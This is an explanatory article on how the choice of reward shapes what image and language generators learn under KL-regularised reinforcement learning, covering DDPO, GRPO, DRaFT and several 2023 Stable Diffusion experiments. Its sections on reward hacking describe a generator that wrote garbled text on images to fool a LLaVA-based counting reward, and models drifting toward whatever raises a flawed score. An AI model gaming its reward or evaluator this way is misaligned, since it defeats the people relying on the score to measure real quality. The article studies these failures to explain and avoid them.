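# How the choice of reward changes what a generative model learns in reinforcement learning

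## How a reward trains a generative model

A generative model is a program that produces new text, pictures or other data after training on a large collection of examples. Most current models take a prompt, a short written request, and return an output to match it. In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate its examples. Those examples include blurry photographs and wrong answers, and a model that imitates well reproduces these too. Developers therefore often add a second stage, in which they let the model generate outputs, give each output a number (the reward), and adjust the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. This second stage is a form of reinforcement learning, and the model before this stage is called the base model. The reward is always an approximation of what people want from the model, and training the same base model with different rewards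 produces noticeably different models.

Most of the evidence on how the choice of reward affects generative models comes from image generators, followed by language models. A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. In its original training, a fixed procedure adds increasing amounts of random noise to real images, and a neural network learns to reverse the process, using the caption as a guide. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, often in 50 steps. Flow-matching models are closely related and normally follow a deterministic path from the starting noise to the image.

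In both families, the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. The model defines a probability distribution over outputs, and training on a reward shifts probability from some outputs to others.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

People judge a picture or an answer on many things at once, and nobody has a formula for their overall judgment. But training requires a number for each of tens of thousands of outputs, so developers use a proxy reward, a computable score that stands in for what people want. Four kinds of proxy reward are common.

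| Kind of reward | Where the number comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | A network predicts how attractive people would find the image, without reading the prompt | The LAION aesthetics predictor, which learned from 176,000 human ratings |
| Preference reward | A network learns from people's choices between two outputs for the same prompt | ImageReward and PickScore, for images |
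| Checkable reward | A fixed procedure tests the output | An object detector counts the dogs; a unit test runs the code |
| Judge model | A general-purpose language or vision-language model assesses the output | A language model reads two answers and picks the better one |

Aesthetic scores and preference rewards both come from a reward model, a neural network trained to output the score. For preference rewards, this training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bradley–Terry assumes that the chance of people preferring one output to another is a logistic function of the difference between the two outputs' scores. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the network until these differences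 fit the recorded choices. Because only the differences matter, adding ten to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

A reward model can fit its data well and still be a poor training target. Liu and colleagues distinguish the true utility of an output, which nobody observes, from its learned score. Average error is a limited guide to how useful the reward model will be, because training favours outputs with high scores, including those scored high by mistake. As the generator trains, it also begins to produce outputs that were rare or absent when people made the original comparisons, and a reward model that is accurate on those comparisons may be inaccurate on the new outputs.

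Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) describe a generator that wrote a garbled number on the picture instead of drawing the requested number of animals. The reward curve alone cannot reveal such a failure, because it rises whether or not the images improve. Detecting it requires a held-out measure, which is a score or human rating not used in training. If this measure stops improving while the proxy reward keeps rising, training has continued past the point where it helps, which is called over-optimisation.

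Researchers use these terms loosely. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, use "reward hacking" for a generator that ended up making nearly the same high-scoring image every time. That outcome, called diversity collapse, is worth distinguishing from reward hacking because it can happen even when the reward contains no mistakes.

### The objective and its optimum

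Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if training only maximised the average reward, the best possible model would produce only the highest-scoring output, or only those tied for highest. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because any probability given to a lower-scoring output would reduce the average. Such a model would be unsuitable for users who want variety, such as ten different pictures of a dog.

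The standard remedy is to charge the model for moving away from the base model. Write $\pi_0$ for the base model's distribution over outputs, $\pi$ for the trained model's, and $r(x)$ for the reward of output $x$. Training then tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

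$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right].$$

The penalty for moving away from the base model is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one, averaged over the trained model's outputs. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty, so lowering it lets the model move further from its base to increase the reward.

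This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

Each output's new probability is its base probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divided by $Z$, the total of these products over all outputs, so that the probabilities sum to one.

The proof is short. From the definition of $\pi^*$, the reward of any output equals $\beta \log(\pi^*(x)/\pi_0(x)) + \beta \log Z$. Put that into the objective, and the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel to leave

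$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the only maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on flow-matching image models, gives this argument for continuous outputs and a bounded reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula back through statistical physics and the control theory of the 2000s, and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

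For the choice of reward, the useful thing about the formula is how little of it changes. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that training on human preference and training on verified correctness share this objective, and that only the source of $r$ differs. The same holds for an aesthetic score or a judge's verdict. Keep the base model and $\beta$ fixed, and any difference between two ideal trained models must come from the numbers that the two rewards assign. (Real algorithms only approximate the optimum, as the same paper says, so this is a guide to the direction of travel more than a forecast.)

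### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that for the prompt "a dog", a base model can make only four images, which are a plain photo, a studio photo, an oil painting, and a garish, distorted image that almost nobody would want. Reward A is a score that rises with strong colour and painterly texture, and the distorted image wrongly gets the highest score. Reward B is a pass-or-fail check for whether the image is a photograph of a dog.

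| Image | Base share | Reward A | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.5 | Reward B | Share at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photo | 70% | 0 | 33% | 6% | 1 | 77% |
| Studio photo | 20% | 1 | 26% | 13% | 1 | 22% |
| Oil painting | 9% | 2 | 32% | 44% | 0 | 1% |
| Garish distorted image | 1% | 3 | 10% | 36% | 0 | 0.1% |

For reward A at $\beta = 1$, the multipliers $\exp(r/\beta)$ are 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Multiplying the base shares by these gives 0.70, 0.54, 0.67 and 0.20, which sum to 2.11. Dividing each by that sum gives the percentages in the table, which add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.

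The penalty keeps the model from making only the distorted image, even though that image has the highest reward. A model that always made it would get the full reward of 3, but it would be making the image 100 times as often as the base model does. Its penalty would be the logarithm of 100, about 4.6, so its total would be −1.6. The untouched base model has an average reward of 0.41 and no penalty. The mixture in the table has an average reward of 1.17 and a penalty of a little over 0.42, for a total of about 0.75, the highest of any mixture.

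Reward B illustrates the first of two lessons, which is that outputs with equal reward keep their base proportions. The base model makes 3.5 plain photos for every studio photo, and it still does after training, because both kinds score 1 and so get the same multiplier. Korbak and colleagues give a similar example for language models. If a chatbot is trained not to curse, then in the ideal solution every curse-free reply keeps its old probability relative to the other curse-free replies. A reward that ignores style therefore preserves the base model's mix of styles among equally scored outputs, at least at the optimum. In a real network, all outputs share the same parameters, so training that changes the probability of one image can also shift others with the same score.

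This preservation also has a drawback. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a weak KL penalty, or a reward that scores all correct answers equally, tends to define a target distribution that is already concentrated on a few answers. If the base model solves a problem one way 99 times in 100 and another way once, a reward that only checks correctness will keep that ratio. On their account, some of the lack of diversity comes from the objective itself, so better optimisation would only reproduce it more closely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the average-reward term and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs tuning.

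A small $\beta$ also favours rare outputs that the reward overrates. In the base model, the plain photo is 70 times as common as the distorted image. Training with reward A multiplies the distorted image's frequency relative to the photo by $\exp(3/\beta)$, which is 20 at $\beta = 1$, about 400 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 160,000 at $\beta = 0.25$. The distorted image overtakes the plain photo near $\beta = 0.7$ and makes up 85% of the output at $\beta = 0.25$. The average reward rises from 0.41 in the base model to 1.17 and then 2.10 in the two columns of the table, so someone watching only the score would see steady progress.

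This kind of mistake is easy to miss before training. The base model produces the distorted image about once in a hundred outputs, so a test of the reward on typical outputs would rarely include it.

For a preference reward, combining the two formulas shows how $\beta$ controls the effect of annotators' preferences. If people prefer one output to another three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and under the Bradley–Terry model the exponential of the score gap is 3. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the base model's odds of the preferred output over the other by 3. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, so a mild majority preference among annotators nearly rules out the other output.

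The scale of the reward matters in the same way, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the solution. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. At the same $\beta$, an aesthetic score that runs from 1 to 10 and a check that returns 0 or 1 differ in how strongly they influence the model.

### Training from the score alone

The formula describes where training should end, but it can't be applied directly because nobody can list every possible image and reweight the list. Algorithms have to work from samples instead. One large group of them, the policy gradient methods, use only the reward's numerical value. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the generative model. These methods sample an output from the model, compare its score with the expected score, and adjust the model's parameters to make that output more likely if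 it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse.

This requires knowing how a change in the parameters would alter the output's probability. A language model computes that probability as it generates text, so the calculation is direct. For a diffusion model, the total probability of a finished image is intractable to compute because many different paths of noise lead to the same image.

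Black and colleagues got around this with an algorithm they named denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO. Their idea was to treat each denoising step as an action in its own right. In the usual samplers the network predicts a mean for the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$, and the sampler draws from a bell curve of known width around that mean. The probability of a single step is therefore exact and easy to compute, even though the probability of the whole image is not. With $c$ for the prompt, $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $x_0$ for the finished image, the gradient is

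$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \right].$$

A single score, given at the end of generation, multiplies the gradient of every step. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2025) explain in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* that the algorithm therefore cannot determine whether a fault arose early or late, and that the resulting gradient estimates are noisy.

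In each round of DDPO, the model generated 256 images. The algorithm subtracted from each score a running mean for that prompt and divided by a running standard deviation, so each image was judged against others for the same prompt. The better-performing of DDPO's two variants then made four updates from the same batch. Reusing a batch is risky because the first update changes the model that generated it. DDPO corrects for this by weighting each denoising step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It also clips the ratio, so that an update gains nothing from pushing it beyond a set distance from 1. The clipping comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early work on language models. Black and colleagues found that images needed an unusually tight limit of 0.0001.

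PPO for language models normally relies on an additional network, the value function, to estimate what score was to be expected. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without it. For each prompt the model generates a group of outputs, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

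Training makes outputs with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. The method was first used for text. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), Flow-GRPO was the first algorithm to apply it successfully to visual generation, and related research has grown rapidly since mid-2025. Sampling uses most of the compute, since a single image takes dozens to hundreds of steps.

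The usual sampler for flow-matching models is deterministic after the initial noise, so there are no step probabilities for reinforcement learning to raise or lower. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) explains that Flow-GRPO replaces it with an equivalent sampler that has randomness at each step. The report also describes an alternative, DiffusionNFT, which works in the forward direction by mixing noise back into a finished image and comparing what the current, previous and base versions of the network predict from the noisy result.

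Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between rewards, so a small difference that may be only noise in a reward model affects training as much as a real one. For example, four images that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, and four that score 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 have the same advantages. If all four images fail a pass-or-fail check, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

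The KL penalty is a separate term at each step. When the trained and base samplers draw from normal distributions with the same variance, the divergence at a step is the squared distance between their predicted means, divided by twice the variance. Papers differ on which model the distance is measured from. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models, uses a fixed reference model in its objective. The objective printed in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) uses the model from the previous round, which slows each update but does not by itself tie the model to its starting point. DDPO has no KL term and instead relied on picking by hand the last saved version of each model before the images began to deteriorate. Whether a penalty works better than stopping early is still disputed.

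### Training through the reward

Policy gradients use only the reward's scores, which show that one sample is better than another but not how to change either one to improve it. When the reward is itself a neural network, we can also calculate how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the score. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, can carry this information from the score to the image and back through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters, giving a direction in which to adjust them.

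In DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), a method by Clark and colleagues, the model generates an image in 50 steps, the reward network scores it, and the gradient runs back through all 50 steps. This takes a lot of memory because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every step. To reduce this, they stored only the input to each step and recomputed the rest when needed. They also froze the original weights and trained small additional matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation.

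Gradients can explode over a long chain of steps, and running them back through only part of the chain worked better than the full version and took less computation. DRaFT-K runs the gradient back through only the last K steps, and K = 1 gave the most improvement for the computation used. A change learned at the last step still affects the whole process, because the same network performs every step. A variant, DRaFT-LV, adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, has the network clean it again, and sums the reward gradients over these extra copies. With two copies, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for roughly 10% more computation.

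ReFL (reward feedback learning), a slightly older method, stops denoising early, at a random step near the end. The network then predicts the clean image directly, and the reward is computed on that prediction. The gradient passes through this single prediction step. Clark and colleagues showed that ReFL and the DRaFT variants are cases of one algorithm that differ in where the gradient stops. If ReFL always stops at the last step, it is the same as DRaFT-1.

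Clark and colleagues reported that backpropagating through the reward reached high values on one aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. This method requires a differentiable reward, meaning that small changes in the image produce small, calculable changes in the score. Aesthetic scores and preference rewards for images usually qualify. Unit tests and exact matches with a known answer do not, although some programmed checks have smooth approximations. Text presents a further obstacle because each token is a discrete choice, and an ordinary gradient cannot pass through it. The kind of reward therefore partly determines the algorithm. Image rewards usually allow either approach, while language models rely mostly on policy gradients.

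DRaFT, like DDPO, has no KL term, so how far the model moves from its base depends mostly on how long and how fast it trains. When two rewards have different units and are used with different algorithms for different lengths of time, the resulting models may differ for reasons unrelated to what either reward measures. The most informative experiments keep the base model, prompts and algorithm the same and change only the reward.

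## The same image model trained on different rewards

In 2023, two research groups (Black and colleagues, and Clark and colleagues) each trained copies of one image generator on different rewards and published the resulting pictures side by side. Both used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available diffusion model from 2022. Image generators have improved a great deal since then, but the two papers are still a good place to start because within each one the base model and the training algorithm mostly stay the same while the reward changes.

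### Four rewards from Black and colleagues

Black and colleagues trained with DDPO, their policy gradient algorithm, and gave it four rewards in turn.

| Reward | Where the number comes from | Training prompts | Change in the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressibility | JPEG file size in kilobytes, with a minus sign | 398 animal names | Blank backgrounds, smooth surfaces |
| Incompressibility | JPEG file size in kilobytes | The same 398 names | High-frequency noise |
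| Aesthetic score | The LAION aesthetics predictor | 45 common animals | Photographs turn into drawings |
| Prompt match | LLaVA describes the image, and BERTScore compares the description with the prompt | The 45 animals, each with one of three activities | More faithful scenes that look like cartoons |

The two file-size rewards are the same number with opposite signs, so they rank any set of images in opposite orders. They are useful mainly as a test, because their effects are easy to predict. JPEG compression stores smooth areas in very little space and needs much more for fine, irregular detail, so training for small files should remove detail and training for large files should add it. Both models started from the same point and changed as predicted. The one trained for small files removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left, while the one trained for large files filled its images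 with texture that changes sharply from one pixel to the next.

The effect of the aesthetic score was harder to predict. The prompts were as simple as "a dog" and didn't mention style, yet after training the model made drawings instead of the photographs the base model had made. In a later article about the work, Black and colleagues described these as minimalist black-and-white line drawings and took them as a sign of the kind of image to which the LAION predictor gives high scores.

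Prompt match was the only one of the four rewards that depended on the prompt. Black and colleagues chose scenes that Stable Diffusion often got wrong: an animal washing dishes, playing chess or riding a bike. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each generated picture in text. The reward was how close that description was in meaning to the prompt, as measured by BERTScore. No person rated any images for this reward. The trained model followed its prompts more faithfully, but its pictures also became more cartoon-like, which Black and colleagues had not intended.

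They offered two explanations. The base model may have learned from data in which animals doing human chores appear mostly in cartoons, which would make a more cartoon-like style the easiest way to get the scene right. Or LLaVA may recognise simple, cartoon-like images more easily, in which case cartoons would get higher scores than equally faithful photographs.

An invented example shows how the two explanations differ. Suppose that for "a bear washing dishes" the base model makes 90 photographs of a bear doing something else, 8 cartoons of a bear washing dishes, and 2 photographs of a bear washing dishes. Training on a reward that depends only on content will suppress the 90 failures and leave the other ten in their old proportions, so the share of cartoons rises from 8% to 80%. If this is what happened, the cartoon style came from the base model, and replacing LLaVA with a better describer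 would not have removed it. A better describer might have removed it if using LLaVA biased the reward towards cartoons. Scoring cartoons and photographs of the same scenes with the same reward would help show which explanation is right.

The changes also spread well beyond the training prompts. The aesthetic model applied its new style to animals outside the list of 45 and, a little less strongly, to everyday objects. The prompt-match model improved on activities it had never trained on, such as a dog doing laundry or a duck taking an exam, but much less on inanimate subjects, such as a tree riding a bike. Black and colleagues acknowledged that their prompts were narrow, so their experiments provide little evidence of how the same rewards would affect the full range of user requests.

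### Longer training and the hand-picked checkpoints

Black and colleagues reported that, with all four rewards, continued training eventually destroyed any meaningful content in the images. All of these results come from models whose training stopped before that happened.

The model rewarded for incompressibility ended up producing pure noise. It's debatable whether this counts as reward hacking, because noise is about the hardest kind of image to compress, which is what the model was rewarded for producing. The problem wasn't that file size measured incompressibility badly, but that the reward included nothing else.

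In the counting experiment, where the generator wrote garbled numbers, the reward itself was inaccurate. LLaVA supplied this reward too, and it is prone to typographic attacks, in which writing inside a picture changes a model's answer about what the picture shows. In one case the generator drew eight turtles and wrote "sixx ttutttas" above them, and the writing led LLaVA to score the image as if it showed six. Presumably a few early samples happened to contain letter-like marks and scored slightly better than the rest, so training made such marks more common.

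Black and colleagues knew of no general method for preventing these failures. Instead of a KL penalty, DDPO relied on hand-picked checkpoints (saved versions of each model), and the pictures in the comparison come from those checkpoints. Picking by hand is a reasonable way to show what each reward can teach, but it means the published results reflect a person's judgment as well as the reward. A developer who trained on the same rewards for a long, fixed time without checking the pictures would have got much worse results. Because the checkpoints were hand-picked, the four models may also have trained for different lengths of time, so the amount of change can't be compared between rows of pictures.

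### An error in the aesthetic scorer

The aesthetic results should also be read with caution because the aesthetic scorer was faulty, as Black and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. The problem involved Google's TPU chips, floating-point number formats and the CLIP image encoder, which turns an image into the numbers that the LAION predictor uses to calculate its rating.

Because of the fault, Clark and colleagues did not use DDPO's published aesthetic results when comparing it with their own method. Black's group reran the experiments with the corrected scorer and gave them the new results. DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 7.4, on a scale from 1 to 10, after 50,000 queries to the reward.

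This figure shows that DDPO can raise the real score, but not whether line drawings score especially well on it, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Clark and colleagues also searched for the prompt wording that would get the highest aesthetic score from the untouched base model. The best wording they found asked for a stunning, beautiful oil painting with cinematic lighting and golden-hour light, which is far from a minimalist black-and-white drawing. This evidence is fairly weak, because the search covered only the phrases they tried and training can produce images that no prompt would. Still, it seems safer to attribute the line drawings to one faulty scorer than to the LAION predictor itself.

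The fault does little to weaken the general finding that the model moved towards whatever raised its score. If the fault did cause the line drawings, a technical problem in computing the score changed the model's artistic style, which would be a good example of how training follows the reward as computed, including its errors.

### Three learned scores from the same seeds

Clark and colleagues repeated the comparison with three learned scores, the LAION aesthetic score and two preference rewards, PickScore and Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2). They used the same base model and the same 45 animals, and trained with DRaFT, their method of backpropagating through the reward. The scores behave differently for photographs and for paintings, so the researchers trained two versions of each model. The runs were small. At the settings they list, a model trains for 2,000 steps on four images at a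 time, 8,000 in all, which takes about an hour and a half on four TPU chips.

They then generated images from the same random seeds. A seed fixes the noise from which a diffusion model starts, and the sampler that Clark and colleagues used adds no further noise along the way. Two models with the same prompt and the same seed therefore differ only in their weights. Without this precaution, a reader would be comparing two random draws, and could easily mistake an ordinary difference between draws for an effect of training. (Black and colleagues matched seeds for the same reason.)

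The three rewards led to quite different images. HPSv2 in particular made them more colourful and less photorealistic.

The most informative comparison is between PickScore and HPSv2. The aesthetic score ignores the prompt, so we would expect a model trained on it to learn something different from a model trained on a preference reward. PickScore and HPSv2 are both preference rewards, and both start from the same pretrained network, OpenCLIP-H. They differ mainly in their data. PickScore's choices came from users of a web app who were generating their own pictures, and HPSv2's came from annotators comparing the output of many generators. If two rewards this similar can give one generator visibly different styles, then we can't predict much about how the pictures will look just from knowing that a developer trained on "human preferences".

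However, Clark and colleagues also printed unselected samples from models trained on HPSv2 and on PickScore. They described both models as overfitted to their rewards and, as a result, less diverse and less photorealistic. Training on PickScore also reduces realism if it goes on long enough, so some of the difference between the two rewards may depend on when training stops.

They also repeated the JPEG experiment, but their reward measured how much an image changes when software compresses it by a factor of four and then restores it, rather than its file size. Smaller changes earned higher rewards. The trained model made simple images with single-colour backgrounds. Reversing the reward's sign produced images full of fine, complex texture, and training too long on the reversed reward produced an octopus with more than eight arms. Black and colleagues had found much the same effects using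 file size and DDPO, so the styles are unlikely to be specific to that algorithm.

### CLIP similarity and the raccoon

CLIP is a network trained on images and their captions. It turns each image and each piece of text into a list of numbers, and matching pairs get similar lists. The similarity between a prompt's list and an image's list can therefore be used to score how well the image fits the prompt, without any preference data.

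Clark and colleagues tried the CLIP score as a reward on the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes". The score rose, as intended, but after many steps image quality fell. They described this as a brief exploration, and it covers a single prompt, so it is an example of what can go wrong more than a measure of how often it does.

The same raccoon came out much better in another of their experiments, which trained a model on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, using a large and varied set of prompts. The base model drew a raccoon washing dishes less than half the time, and the trained model almost always did. PickScore and HPSv2 are themselves CLIP networks, trained further on people's choices. Plausibly, this further training led them to give damaged pictures lower scores, which there is little reason to expect from plain similarity to a caption. But the two experiments also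 differed in their prompts and in the number of rewards, so the comparison can't confirm this.

### Rewards from detectors and classifiers

Clark and colleagues based their next rewards on object detection rather than beauty or preference. They used OWL-ViT, a detector that takes an image and a text query, draws a box around each object that fits the query, and gives each box a confidence score. For the prompt "a bowl of fruit", they gave the detector the query "strawberry" and rewarded the generator using either the sum of the confidence scores or the areas of the boxes. Both worked, and the bowls contained more and more strawberries as training went on.

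Each additional strawberry raises the total reward, so the model has an incentive to keep adding them even after a bowl has enough. A user who asked for strawberries in a fruit bowl would probably have been happy with three or four, next to some other fruit. A fixed reward for "at least one strawberry" would have removed that incentive, but it would not have rewarded the model for getting closer. The problem would remain even if the detector identified every strawberry correctly, because it comes from adding up the detections.

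Penalising the detection of an object, instead of rewarding it, removed the object from the images. Clark and colleagues penalised the detection of people for the prompt "a farmer market". Most of the base model's images had people in the background, but after training, all of the images contained only vegetables. They got a similar result with a classifier that flags images unsuitable for work. For the prompt "swimsuit", the base model mostly showed people wearing swimsuits, while the trained model showed swimsuits laid out flat. Both rewards achieved their purpose, but they also changed the subject of the picture. That is acceptable for a clothing catalogue, but less so for someone who wanted a picture of a family at the beach.

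Images from the trained generator sometimes reveal how the scorer works. Clark and colleagues trained the generator to make pictures of mice, dogs and bears that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, would label as cats. The animals mostly kept their original shapes but acquired cat-like textures. This suggests that the classifier relies heavily on texture, as earlier researchers had found by other means. Another experiment rewarded images for differing from copies of themselves rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the generator began producing stylised black-and-white pictures. The style probably arose because the reward formula, though it has no term for colour, adds up squared differences between pixels, which are largest between black and white.

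### Detail where the prompt asks for simplicity

Like Black and colleagues, Clark and colleagues found that a learned style spreads. A model trained on HPSv2 with only the 45 animal prompts used the same style for other subjects. This is useful if the style is wanted everywhere, but a fault when the prompt asks for something else. The model trained on the weighted sum of three rewards sometimes returned an elaborate, detailed image when the prompt asked for a simple drawing, which Clark and colleagues called over-generalisation.

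The excess detail could come from the reward models or from how the generator generalizes. PickScore and HPSv2 both take account of the prompt, so in principle they could give an ornate picture a low score when the user wanted a sketch. They may fail to do so because the people whose choices trained them usually preferred the more detailed of two images and rarely had a prompt that called for simplicity. Alternatively, the scores may be right about sketches, but the generator may have learned to add detail from thousands of other prompts where detail raised the reward, and this may affect its sketches because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. Comparing the rewards of a plain sketch and an elaborate picture for the same "simple drawing" prompt would show whether the scores are wrong. If the sketch already gets the higher score, the remedy is more training prompts of that kind.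 Otherwise, it is a better reward.

### How much matched seeds can establish

When two models start from the same noise and one produces a photograph while the other produces a cartoon, the difference must come from their training. A few pictures are enough to establish that. They can also reveal effects that nobody thought to measure, such as the drift to cartoons, which a chart of the prompt-match score would not have shown.

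Establishing that the reward itself caused the difference requires more evidence. A reward that seems to favour bright colours may just have pushed the model further from its base. Comparing the models at several stages of training, or at equal KL divergence from the base model, would reduce this problem. The difference could also be due to chance in the training run. *PRDP* (2024), a later paper on training image models with rewards, used the same base model, the same mix of three rewards and the same kind of matched-seed pictures, and it criticised earlier reinforcement learning methods as unstable. It focused on making training work on large sets of prompts, but instability also matters for interpreting the pictures. If training is unstable, a second run on the same reward might produce a different style, so repeated runs are needed to distinguish a consistent effect of the reward from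 chance.

Matched pictures are also a poor guide to how often something happens. One image of a raccoon at a sink shows that the model can draw it, but can't show that the model's behaviour changed from "less than half" to "almost always". Diversity is even easier to miss. If a figure shows one seed per prompt, a model that makes nearly the same picture from every seed can look as good as one that makes a hundred different pictures.

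We also can't tell from the pictures which reward is better. Training on HPSv2 made the images more colourful and less photorealistic, and whether that is an improvement depends on whether the user wanted a poster or a photograph. To judge the rewards, we would need ratings from people who know what the prompt was for, or at least a measure that wasn't used in training.

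## The case for scores learned from people's judgements of images

Aesthetic scores and preference rewards rest on the same argument. Almost anyone can say how much they like a picture, or which of two they prefer, without a formula for what makes a picture good. A neural network can learn to predict those judgements, and each prediction takes very little compute.

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) made this case by listing what image generators got wrong. They drew the wrong number of objects, gave people extra or distorted limbs, used styles that most people dislike, and sometimes produced violent or sexual content. A programmer could write a test for the number of objects. It's much harder to see how to write one for a hand that looks wrong, but people notice such a hand at once, and a network can learn from their judgements even if they can't explain them.

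The argument depends on people agreeing to some extent. Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators picked the same image from a pair about 65% of the time, and two of the researchers about 71%, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement of 65% is roughly what we would see if 77% of annotators preferred the same image in each pair. So people share some taste that a model can learn, but a single score will also go against the preferences of a sizeable minority.

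### The LAION predictor

The best-known aesthetic score comes from LAION, a non-profit that releases open datasets and wanted a way to pick attractive images out of billions. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes how he built it. A linear model takes CLIP's list of numbers for the image, called its embedding $e(x)$, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

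$$s(x) = w \cdot e(x) + b.$$

CLIP itself stays fixed, so the ratings determine only $w$ and $b$. As with any aesthetic score, the prompt plays no part.

The model learned to predict how much people said they liked an image, on a scale from 1 to 10. The 176,000 ratings usually cited for it come from only one of its three sources, a collection of AI-generated images called Simulacra Aesthetic Captions. The version in common use also learned from about 250,000 photographs from a competition website and from a smaller set of logos, which Schuhmann added to improve its scores for images containing writing.

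Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where the ratings came from. The competition photographs make up about 60% of the images and have 210 ratings each on average. The AI-generated images make up 34% and have 1.2 ratings each, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of those ratings. Only 18 people rated the logos. The training target for a photograph is therefore the average opinion of about 200 photographers, while for a typical AI-generated image it is one volunteer's opinion.

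The ratings also measure different things. Members of the competition site voted on photographs entered for themes such as skyscapes, and those entered for gloomy themes such as fear tended to get lower votes. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained on the raw averages may score an image's mood as if it were quality.

Schuhmann's own taste also influenced the choice of model. He tried several larger networks, some of which predicted the ratings with less error, but he chose the linear model because he preferred the images it ranked highest.

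NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Classifier*, a current version of the same predictor for filtering and ranking images, takes embeddings normalised to length 1, so the linear score $w \cdot e$ is largest for the embedding that points in the same direction as $w$. That direction is the same for every prompt, so training on this score alone pushes pictures of dogs, bridges and bowls of soup towards the same embedding. The base model and the KL penalty may still keep them apart.

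According to Schuhmann, the team behind Stable Diffusion had also trained its first version on images that this predictor scored at 5 or above, before anyone used the predictor as a reward. The aesthetic experiments of 2023 therefore pushed the model further towards the preferences already used to select its training data.

### Learning from choices

Ratings are awkward to compare, because one person's 7 may be another's 5. Asking people to choose between two images for the same prompt avoids the problem. To learn from such choices, developers turn the Bradley–Terry model into a loss, a number that training tries to make small. If $s_w$ is the network's score for the chosen image and $s_l$ its score for the rejected one, the loss for that pair is

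$$L = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ gives the predicted chance of the choice the person made, and the loss is small when that chance is high.

| Gap $s_w - s_l$ | Predicted chance of the actual choice | Loss | Strength of the push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
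| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Suppose someone compares two pictures of a fox and picks the first, but the network scores them 0.2 and 1.2. The gap is −1, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the first score and lowers the second. Once the gap reaches 2, the same choice has about a sixth of its original effect. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the network still gets wrong.

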